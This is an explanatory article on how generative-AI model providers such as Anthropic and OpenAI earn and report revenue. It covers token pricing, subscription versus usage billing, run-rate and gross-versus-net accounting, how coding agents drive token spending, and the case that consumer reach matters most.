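# Business and consumer revenue in generative AI: how coding agents shape competition between model providers

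## How model providers earn money and how the revenue is counted

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other material on request. A few companies, called model providers, train the large models behind it and sell access to them. They include OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their customers are consumers, who mostly use the chatbots, and businesses, which build the models into their own software and increasingly give them whole office and programming tasks.

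ChatGPT, the most widely used of the providers' own chatbots, had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the same month, which is easier to reach because it includes people who open the app only once a month. Anthropic nevertheless has more revenue than OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $80 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

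According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers. Large customers spent an average of roughly $2.2 million each, and smaller ones roughly $230. A provider can therefore have a modest audience and a very large income if some of its customers pay by usage.

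### Tokens, the API and the price list

A model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper PDF is about 125,000.

Tokens are also the unit of sale. A company that wants to use a model in its own software connects to the provider's application programming interface (API). For example, an insurer might write a program that sends each incoming claim to the API and gets back a summary. The provider counts the tokens in the input (the claim and the instructions) and the output (the summary), and charges a separate rate for each.

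Three Claude models cover most of the range. The Sonnet and Opus prices are from Anthropic's October 2026 price list, and the Fable price is from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the version it released in November.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | Faster, cheaper everyday tasks |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Long coding and office tasks |
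| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | The hardest technical work |

Output costs five times as much as input on all three models, and each model costs twice as much as the one below it. Fable 5.1, the previous version, cost $10 for input and $50 for output.

Few large customers pay exactly these rates. Anthropic halves the Sonnet and Opus prices for work that can wait, and negotiates volume discounts case by case. It also charges much less to read text that a model has already processed and stored, at 20 cents per million tokens on each of the three models. This discount matters a good deal when a program repeatedly sends the same long document. Customers pay double for faster output from Opus or Fable.

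Anthropic's documentation includes a sample bill for a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At Opus 5.5 prices, the input costs 20 cents and the output 30 cents. Anthropic charges another 8 cents for running the session on its own machines, for a total of 58 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens are stored text, the total falls to about 43 cents. The same session on Fable 5.2, without stored text, costs $1.08.

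### What a coding agent does

A chatbot can suggest a fix for a bug, but a person has to paste it into the right file, run the program and ask again if it fails. A coding agent does these steps itself. Anthropic's Claude Code reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and tests, and returns a set of changes for a developer to review. OpenAI's Codex is its closest rival. Workplace agents do office tasks in the same way, such as searching a company's documents, updating a spreadsheet and drafting a presentation. Each step is a further call to the model, as Sacra points out, so a customer's spending can grow with the number and length of tasks even if the number of users stays the same.

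### Subscriptions, usage billing and advertising

The other common way to charge is a fixed monthly fee per user. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists Pro, the basic paid plan, at $20 and the next plan up at $100. The remaining prices below come from AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*, a third-party guide from 2026.

| Plan | Price per month | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Chat within tight limits, no Claude Code |
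| Pro | $20 | Higher limits and Claude Code |
| Max | $100 | Five times Pro's usage |
| Ultra | $200 | Ten times Pro's weekly usage |
| Team | $25 or $125 a seat | Shared workspaces and central administration |
| Enterprise | From $20 a seat, plus usage | Security and audit controls, tokens charged separately |

(A seat is one named user in a company's account. Team seats cost $20 or $100 a month on annual billing.)

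A provider that charges a flat fee can lose money on heavy users. At API prices, a million tokens of Opus 5.5 output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $20, and an agent that runs all day can process a lot of text. Anthropic therefore caps how much most individual subscribers can use in five hours and in a week. How fast they reach the cap depends on the model, the length of the chats and the size of the files. Subscribers who want more can buy usage credits, and Pro subscribers need those credits to use Fable at all. On the Enterprise plan, the seat fee covers access, and the customer pays separately for tokens at API rates.

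Subscription revenue comes from fixed fees, while consumption revenue rises and falls with the number of tokens used. If a developer on a Pro plan doubles the number of tasks given to Claude Code, Anthropic still receives $20, until the developer hits a limit. If the developer's employer pays by the token, Anthropic's income from those tasks roughly doubles. Consumption revenue can also fall quickly. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus (Form S-1) that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign non-cancellable contracts with a minimum spend. According to Sacra, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September 2026, less than it had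 booked in the previous three months.

Usage billing can also be uncomfortable for the buyer, because individual developers in effect decide the size of the bill. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money* that Uber, for example, had reportedly balked at its bill. Rolfes expects Anthropic to move towards charging per completed task. That would make costs easier for customers to plan, but Anthropic would bear the extra cost when a task takes more tokens than expected.

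Advertising lets providers earn money from users who pay little or nothing. OpenAI has begun to show advertisements to users of ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go tiers, and a spokesperson told Forlini in December 2026 that the advertising business was "scaling rapidly". Advertisers pay for attention, so this revenue grows with the number of users and the time they spend. Until advertising covers the cost of a free user's tokens, the provider bears it. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would remain free of advertisements, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising model in the company's prospectus.

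### Consumption revenue is not the same as business revenue

In the first nine months of 2026, consumption brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue and subscriptions 21%, according to Sacra's figures from the prospectus. This split doesn't separate businesses from consumers, because both can buy subscriptions or pay for consumption. A firm that puts 50 employees on standard Team seats pays $1,250 a month, all of which is subscription revenue. A student who pays for a hobby project through the API is a consumer but produces consumption revenue. Enterprise customers pay in both ways. Kahn comes close to equating consumption with businesses and subscriptions with consumers, describing consumption revenue as money from enterprise customers and contrasting it with "individual subscriptions".

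Many API customers are software companies that build Claude into apps they sell. If an app's users are consumers, their money reaches Anthropic as consumption revenue from a business.

Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, separately estimated that enterprise clients accounted for approximately 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026. This share is easy to confuse with the consumption share, which is close in size but measures how customers pay rather than who they are. Selling more Team seats, for example, would raise the enterprise share and lower the consumption share.

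### Run rate and recognised revenue

Most revenue figures in the news are run rates, which a company calculates by scaling its sales over a recent short period up to a full year. Recognised revenue is what the company has booked for a past period under accounting rules, as it delivered the service. The two are nearly equal when sales are steady but can differ widely when a business is growing fast.

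Suppose a provider sells $100 million of tokens in January and its monthly sales rise by $100 million each month, reaching $1.2 billion in December. Its recognised revenue for the year is the sum of the twelve months, $7.8 billion. Its run rate at the end of December is twelve times that month's sales, $14.4 billion. The provider would earn that much next year if every month matched December, but customers who pay by usage have not committed to keep spending at that level.

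There was a similar gap at Anthropic, which ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but recognised $4.585 billion in revenue over the year, according to Sacra. Comparing one company's run rate with another's recognised revenue can therefore make one look twice as large as the other even if they earn the same amount.

Run rate is also an informal measure, and Forlini notes that it may be based on a quarter, a month or a single day. The shorter the period, the more one unusually good stretch can distort the result. Anthropic's run rates can now be checked against its recognised revenue. In late May 2026 the company gave a run rate of $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month, and its recognised revenue for April to June averaged $3.85 billion a month. In July it gave a run rate of more than $65 billion, about $5.4 billion a month by Rolfes's calculation for Lauricella, and its recognised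 revenue for July to September averaged $5.65 billion a month. These two run rates, at least, were a fair guide to revenue in the quarters around them. Outsiders cannot make the same check for OpenAI, which is still private and declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

### Gross and net reporting

The two companies also differ in what they count as a sale. Many businesses buy models through a cloud provider (a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that rents out computing capacity) because they already have a contract and account there. Sales through these providers made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

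When a customer spends a dollar on Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic uses gross reporting. It counts the whole dollar as revenue and records the fee Amazon keeps as a sales and marketing expense. OpenAI uses net reporting when a customer buys access to its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It counts only the part of each dollar that it receives, which Patience put at about 20 cents.

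US accounting rules permit both methods, depending on which company is the principal in the sale and which is an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says the test is who controls the relationship with the client and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud provider as a sales channel. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they made to the regulator.

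The choice of accounting method explains only a small part of the gap between the dollar that Anthropic counts and the 20 cents that OpenAI counts. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters' reporting of the draft prospectus, puts the fee that Amazon and Google took in 2025 at about 16 cents in the dollar, so Anthropic would count about 84 cents if it switched to net reporting. The rest of the gap comes from each company's terms with its cloud partners. Anthropic keeps most of what the customer pays, while OpenAI kept a small part on those Azure sales.

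About half of Anthropic's sales involve no cloud marketplace, so the effect on its total revenue is smaller still. The fees came to $351 million in 2025, just under 8% of that year's revenue. A person familiar with the company's finances similarly told Axios that net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure by about 6% to 10%. OpenAI has complained to investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. That is about right for a run rate of $65 billion, but the difference is too small to account for Anthropic's lead.

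The 20-cent example applies only to OpenAI's revenue before its arrangement with Microsoft changed. On 27 April 2026 the two companies announced, in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, that Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share and that OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud. The payment had covered OpenAI products that Microsoft resells on its own cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a separate 20% revenue share, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The two payments are easy to confuse because the percentages are about the same. How OpenAI reports sales through its new cloud partners will depend on the terms it has agreed with each of them.

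### What would make a lead last

An investor cannot tell from one quarter's revenue, however carefully counted, whether the customers will still be there a year later. That depends in part on switching cost, which is the money, work and risk involved in moving from one provider to another. For a small program that calls an API, switching may take an afternoon of changing settings and testing the results. A large company may have to rewrite the instructions its staff have built up, connect the new model to internal systems, obtain a new security approval and accept that something that used to work may break.

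Customers can also use several providers at once and move work between them, which is called multi-homing. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a given task best. Cloud marketplaces make this easier because a company can buy Claude and Gemini through the same Google account. A customer that multi-homes has already done much of the work of switching, and a provider can lose most of that customer's spending while still keeping it as a customer.

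A durable advantage lets a provider earn more than its costs even after rivals offer a comparable model. High switching costs, cheaper computing, or control of the software in which people already work might provide one. Having the best model this month does not provide one by itself, because that lead disappears with a rival's next release.

Opinions on who has such an advantage fall into roughly four groups. Some analysts and investors think business customers and coding agents matter most, because spending there grows as companies delegate more work. Others think consumer reach matters most, because a provider with a billion users can sell them subscriptions, show them advertisements and sell to their employers. A third group expects the owners of clouds and workplace software, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, to win, because they already own the data centres and hold the accounts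 through which companies buy. A fourth group considers the models interchangeable and expects no lead to last, because customers will move to whichever provider is better or cheaper.

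## The case that business customers and coding agents matter most

People who take this view start from how much each user consumes. Asking a chatbot a question uses perhaps a couple of thousand tokens, while having an agent program for an afternoon can use millions. If an employer pays by the token, the provider earns revenue on all of them.

This view also depends on companies delegating more work to agents over time. Its supporters expect this because software is easy to check and buyers find out early whether an agent is any good. After a company starts, its developers give agents more and longer tasks, and its bill rises without a new sale. The company can then use the same agent for contracts and spreadsheets, which occupy far more employees than programming does.

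### Why an agent uses so many tokens

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a coding agent resends the whole history at every step: the instructions, the files it has opened, the commands it has run and their results.

Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, an illustrative short chat with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.4 cents, of which 0.4 cents is for the question and 1 cent for the answer.

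Now suppose an agent fixes a bug in 40 steps. The first prompt contains 11,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 1,500 tokens and the commands return another 500, so the prompt grows by 2,000 tokens a step and reaches 89,000 at the last step. The 40 prompts add up to 2 million input tokens, and the output comes to 60,000. The customer pays $8 for input and $1.20 for output. The total of $9.20 is more than 650 times the price of the chat.

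An agent that starts with *a* tokens and adds *d* tokens at each of *n* steps sends *na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. An 80-step task would need 7.2 million input tokens, 3.6 times as many as the 40-step task.

These made-up counts are close to measured ones. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens on average as a conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. In the example above, the ratio is about 1,400. (Bai and colleagues call the growth in input exponential. With a steady amount added at each step it is quadratic, which is quite enough.)

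Few customers would pay the full $9.20, because stored text is discounted. *Context Has a Price* (2026) gives the bill as *U* + *cC* + *pO*, where *U* is the number of input tokens at full price, *C* the number read from storage (the cache) and *O* the number of output tokens. The prices of cached input and output, relative to full-price input, are *c* and *p*. For Opus 5.5, *c* is 0.05 and *p* is 5. If the customer pays full price only once for each of the agent's 89,000 tokens, the bill falls to $1.94, excluding any charge for storing the text.

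| Illustrative task | Full-price input tokens | Cached input tokens | Output tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | $0.014 |
| Agent, no caching | 2,000,000 | 0 | 60,000 | $9.20 |
| Agent, full caching | 89,000 | 1,911,000 | 60,000 | $1.94 |

The agent still costs about 140 times as much as the chat. The discount also requires the beginning of the prompt to stay the same. If the agent changes an early part, perhaps to drop a file it no longer needs, the customer pays full price again for everything after the change. Reading the example's last prompt costs about 2 cents from the cache and 36 cents without it, so an attempt to save tokens can raise the bill.

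Caching can work nearly this well in practice. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) is a case study of a company whose developers used Claude Code with an Opus model. Each request carried about 480,000 input tokens, 99.3% of which came from the cache, and caching cut the cost by 88.6%. The company sent about 760 input tokens for every output token, compared with 33 in the example. At today's Opus prices, cached input alone would make up almost four-fifths of its bill, even at 20 cents per million tokens.

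Using more tokens does not reliably produce better work. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. Success rates rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, also used over 1.5 million more tokens per task on average than OpenAI's GPT-5. Some of what customers pay for is therefore waste, and a more efficient rival can undercut it. The case that business customers and coding agents matter most holds only if companies find new work for agents faster than the agents become more efficient.

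### Why software came first

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academic collaborators, describes software as a field where AI output is "comparatively easy to verify". A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug can check the result by running the program's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error and tries again without human help. Contracts have no equivalent test, so someone who knows the law has to read the agent's draft, which can take up much of the time the agent saved. Software tests miss some problems, such as clumsy design or security holes, but a buyer still learns within days whether a coding agent is worth having.

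The study's figures from June 2026 show that 17.3% of OpenAI's business users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex accounted for 63.3% of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined. This implies that a Codex user got about ten times as many output tokens from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT. Among people with personal accounts, fewer than 1% used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output, which implies a ratio of at least 20 for the same comparison.

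OpenAI sells the product, and outsiders cannot check its data. But the figures probably understate the gap between agents and chat, because they count only output, and the two differ mainly in how much input they process.

Anthropic was first to sell a coding agent of this kind on a large scale. It launched Claude Code in February 2025, according to Sacra, and OpenAI followed with a command-line version of Codex in April and a cloud version in May. Claude Code's run rate reached $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment site InterCapital. PitchBook (2026) treated Claude Code as Anthropic's main protection against rivals and still used the $2.5 billion figure in its second-quarter research.

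There is no current public figure for Claude Code alone. Anthropic's prospectus divides revenue into consumption and subscriptions, and Claude Code brings in both.

Going by the February figure, Claude Code made up roughly an eighth of Anthropic's revenue at the time. Anthropic recognised $4.731 billion from January to March, or about $19 billion at an annual rate. The estimate is rough because revenue was climbing steeply during the quarter. If Claude Code had kept that share, its run rate would have been about $10 billion at the end of October, but Anthropic has not said whether it did.

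The case for coding agents rests on wider demand as well as on the product behind that eighth. InterCapital describes software engineering as the largest single use of Claude across all customers, and that includes coding products that other companies build on Anthropic's API. Anthropic has a weaker hold on demand from those products, because the companies that own them choose which model to use.

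### How spending grows inside a company

PitchBook's Rolfes told Lauricella that the growth came from more customers using more agents, with each agent taking more steps and each task using more tokens. The rise in the number of very large customers is consistent with that. Patience reported 500 customers spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic in February 2026 and more than 1,000 by early April. The number had passed 1,900 by 30 September, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which covers the amended prospectus of 2 November.

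These counts understate the growth, because Anthropic changed the test. For the earlier counts, it scaled each customer's recent spending up to a year, but for the September count it added up what each customer had paid over twelve months. A company that began paying $200,000 a month in July would have passed the earlier test but failed the later one, because it had paid only $600,000 by the end of September. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year ago, was about 900%, so much of the growth came from companies that were already paying.

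Users are also requesting longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimated that in December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users requested at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An automated classifier estimated task length from the wording of the requests, so these figures don't measure whether Codex completed the tasks.

Supporters of this view think sales to businesses still have a lot of room to grow. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that about half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter of 2026, those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. "We are so early," wrote the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who pointed to 300 million businesses outside China that spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on business software.

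Bajarin's comparison leaves Anthropic less room to grow than it first appears to. The company's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, already more than 5% of the $1.5 trillion that businesses worldwide spend on software. To grow another tenfold, Anthropic would need about half of that budget, or some of the money that companies now spend on wages and outside services. Its supporters have the second source in mind. The 0.1% figure shows that large companies could afford this, but not that they would choose to buy it.

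Usage within OpenAI gives some idea of how much usage elsewhere could grow. Johnston and colleagues found that on an average day, the heaviest 1% of OpenAI employees had agents running for about 71 hours in total, which is possible only with several working at once. Over one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once, while 67.4% of business users elsewhere never had more than one. If other companies worked as OpenAI does, their token use would rise many times over, even with no new users.

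But OpenAI puts no limit on how much its employees use, and they do not pay the bill. The paper warns that the company is not typical. An ordinary finance department sees a price on every task and may start to ration use. The research firm Forrester reported in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (June 2026) that some organisations had already cut back because of the cost, and it advised its clients to resist long-term contracts.

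That advice matters because supporters also claim that business revenue is safer than consumer revenue. PitchBook argued that business customers are bound by contracts, while consumers stay only out of habit. By September, Rolfes, from the same firm, was more careful and told Lauricella that Anthropic's revenue looked "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". That seems more accurate, because many of Anthropic's customers can easily cut their usage.

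The work companies put into adopting agents may do more than contracts to keep them using agents. In the OpenAI study, 26.6% of Codex users had begun using "skills", which are saved instructions for a complicated routine that colleagues can share. The study found large differences in use between groups with access to the same model, and it suggests that the benefit depends on whether an organisation rearranges its work around delegating and checking. A company that has done so is unlikely to give up agents, though it may still change providers.

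### Who pays Anthropic

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic received $26.3 billion in consumption revenue (79% of the total) and $6.9 billion in subscription revenue (21%). A small number of customers account for most of the money, according to the customer counts at each spending level that Rijo and Sacra report from the prospectus.

| Revenue from the customer, year to 30 September 2026 | Number of customers |
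|---|---|
| $10 million or more | About 250 |
| $1 million to $10 million | About 1,650 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | About 10,000 |
| Less than $100,000 | About 40 million |

Customers in the top three rows paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue for the year. The 10,000 in the third row each paid less than $1 million, so together they paid less than $10 billion. The roughly 1,900 customers in the top two rows therefore paid at least $16 billion, or 45% of the year's revenue.

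The average of $2.2 million for customers above $100,000 overstates what a typical one paid. The five largest customers paid about $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Without them, the average falls to $1.5 million at most, and most of the 11,900 paid less than $1 million.

The 40 million small customers paid about $230 each, close to the price of a year on the $20-a-month Pro plan. Together they brought in about $9.2 billion, twice Anthropic's entire revenue in 2025. The group includes small firms as well as consumers, so this total does not measure consumer revenue alone. Still, a provider that sells mainly to businesses can earn a lot from customers who each pay very little.

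Fried lists the five largest customers among the bad signs in the prospectus, because they supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. None of them supplied more than 10%. Their share is also falling. According to Sacra, everyone outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the five. For the nine months to average 25%, their share in the first half must have been about 29%. (The five largest customers in one quarter may not be the same companies as the five largest over nine months, so this is approximate.)

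If all five halved their spending at once, Anthropic would lose about $1.8 billion in revenue a quarter at third-quarter levels. That is a third of the $5.4 billion by which its quarterly revenue had just grown. Anthropic could survive the loss, although it has promised to pay for computing capacity years ahead because it expects to grow.

A bigger danger is that other customers would follow the five. If the five moved because a rival had released a better or cheaper model, the next 250 customers would have the same reason to move. Concentration therefore matters less than whether large customers in general stay.

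Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried writes that some outside experts think much of this revenue comes from distillation, in which a company asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If they are right, part of Anthropic's business demand comes from firms building substitutes for its product, and Anthropic will lose that revenue as it enforces its rules.

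Revenue growth has also slowed, from $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026 to $5.4 billion between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown on users disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's improved, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

October's run rate does not yet show a recovery. Anthropic calculates it by scaling 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges up to a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The result is about 19% above annualized third-quarter revenue. Because mid-October is two months after the middle of the third quarter, this is a pace of about 30% a quarter, down from 47%. That is still fast growth, but if Mowshowitz is right about the cause, revenue from agents depends a good deal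 on having the best model at the time.

### From code to other office work

A coding agent becomes a workplace agent when it is given a folder of contracts or sales figures instead of source code. Anthropic sold one called Cowork, and in September 2026 began merging it with ordinary chat so that subscribers can hand over a long task without choosing a separate product. Sacra mentions a reported case at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, where Claude helped shorten an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days.

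OpenAI has seen the same spread among its employees. In January 2026 its engineers used Codex for more than half of their AI output, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Johnston and colleagues report that Codex's share in departments like these reached about 20% by early April, then rose to about 75% within a month. At the time, OpenAI was running training sessions and pressing every department to adopt Codex.

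Other companies are far behind. In June, the average legal employee at OpenAI's business customers got 1.9% of their output tokens from Codex, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer. The engineers' share had grown fivefold since the start of the year, so the legal share may also rise. But legal work is still harder to check than code, and most firms will not push their staff to use agents as hard as a company that makes them. For now, the evidence that agents are worth using is much stronger for software than for other office work.

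A provider that moves into office work can also lose business from its existing customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing product, Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Each new profession Anthropic enters is likely to contain companies that already buy its models.

OpenAI has meanwhile caught up quickly in users. Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in February 2026 and 5 million in early June. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers made up about 20% of the June total and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, its own workplace agent. Codex and ChatGPT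 Work together passed 8 million users within days, according to 董's article *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The rush strained OpenAI's computers. Traffic in the first 48 hours was about double the previous peak. OpenAI cut the amount of text Codex could hold at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, because the larger limit had led to unexpected charges. When OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic responded within hours by raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% and extending a promotional price on its Fable 5 model.

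The two products together had 10 million users on 21 July, according to 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. They had more than 35 million weekly users by 30 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The latest figure, published on 17 October in 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), is more than 40 million weekly users.

These numbers do not form a single series, because the count covers only Codex through June and includes ChatGPT Work from July, when OpenAI had already made it available to everyone with the desktop app. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that in July OpenAI did not explain what counted as an active user. OpenAI was also giving away a lot of usage by resetting everyone's limits at each new million users and suspending the five-hour cap on paid plans. A user who runs one free task counts the same as a developer who runs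 three agents all day.

OpenAI has not published revenue for Codex or ChatGPT Work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said its business with companies doubled in the third quarter, according to Reuters reporting in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). That is faster than Anthropic's 47% growth in the same quarter, but Anthropic's figure covers its whole business. Brockman's figure also can't be converted into dollars without a starting amount.

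Even so, Codex's growth is evidence against treating business customers and consumer reach as separate advantages. OpenAI launched its coding agent two months after Anthropic, but Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users until early 2026. Much of the later growth came after OpenAI put agents inside an app that people already used for chat. More than 40 million weekly users is about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI can still offer agents to many more people.

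## The case that consumer reach matters most

In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's chief financial officer treats consumers and businesses as parts of one market. Friar (2026) argues that free access, partly funded by advertising, lets people find out what AI is useful for. Some subscribe, and many take ChatGPT to work. Each better model then reaches more than a billion people through an app they already use.

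People who back this view add that a rival with enough computing power can match a model within months, but can't as easily change which app a billion people open when they have a question. If that's right, OpenAI can fall behind for a release or two without losing most of its users, because they won't notice or won't bother to leave.

### How many people use ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work*, and about 900 million in late February 2026. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026).

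OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), published on 31 July, reported "more than one billion active users" without specifying the period over which they were counted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* notes that the count also covered Codex and ChatGPT Work. A month later, OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. By 29 September that number had reached 1.2 billion, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), and OpenAI was still using the 1.2 billion figure in early December.

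After February, ChatGPT took five months to add 100 million users, then two months to add another 200 million. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* links the slow spring to stronger competition. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) said in mid-August that ChatGPT's growth had stalled, around the time it was picking up again. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work and GPT-6 Astra between July and early September, and these new products are the most likely reason for the faster growth. That is good for OpenAI but counts against the argument about habit, because it suggests that the size of the audience depends on how good the latest release is.

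The Gemini app had a billion monthly users in August 2026. To compare that with ChatGPT's weekly count, suppose half of them open the app every week and the other half open it on one day a month. In any given week, about 7/30 of the second group, or roughly 117 million people, would open it, giving Gemini about 620 million weekly users. The real number could be well above or below that. ChatGPT is probably still ahead, but by less than a factor of two if this estimate is roughly right.

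The best evidence that people form a habit comes from OpenAI's own study of individual plans. Friar reports that six months after signing up, people sent about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. I would expect the second number to rise regardless, since a running total can't fall.

The first is more useful, though it would be more informative if Friar said whether the average includes people who had stopped using ChatGPT by then. If they are excluded, the average could rise just because light users left. Someone who sends more messages to ChatGPT each month may also be sending more to Gemini.

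### How many of them pay

OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, a number Friar had already given on 10 November, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. This count includes business plans, while the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February covered consumer plans only (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI also had 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so growth since then is better measured from 59 million.

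| Date | Paying users | Weekly users | Share who pay | Plans in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 35 million | About 700 million | 5% | Plus ($20) and Pro ($200) |
| February 2026 | 59 million | 900 million | 6.6% | Consumer and business |
| December 2026 | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 8.3% | Consumer and business |

The July 2025 row comes from Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). OpenAI then projected that 8.5% of weekly users would pay by 2030. It has roughly reached that share four years early, partly through business seats and a cheaper plan.

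OpenAI has probably missed a more recent target. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reported that the company expected to have 122 million consumer subscribers in 2026, helped by an $8 plan with advertisements. If OpenAI still has at least 9 million business seats, it has around 90 million consumer subscribers, about a quarter below the forecast with a month left in the year.

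If 100 million people each paid $20 a month, OpenAI would receive $24 billion a year. It would receive $16.8 billion if half of them were on the $8 plan instead, and $9.6 billion if all of them were.

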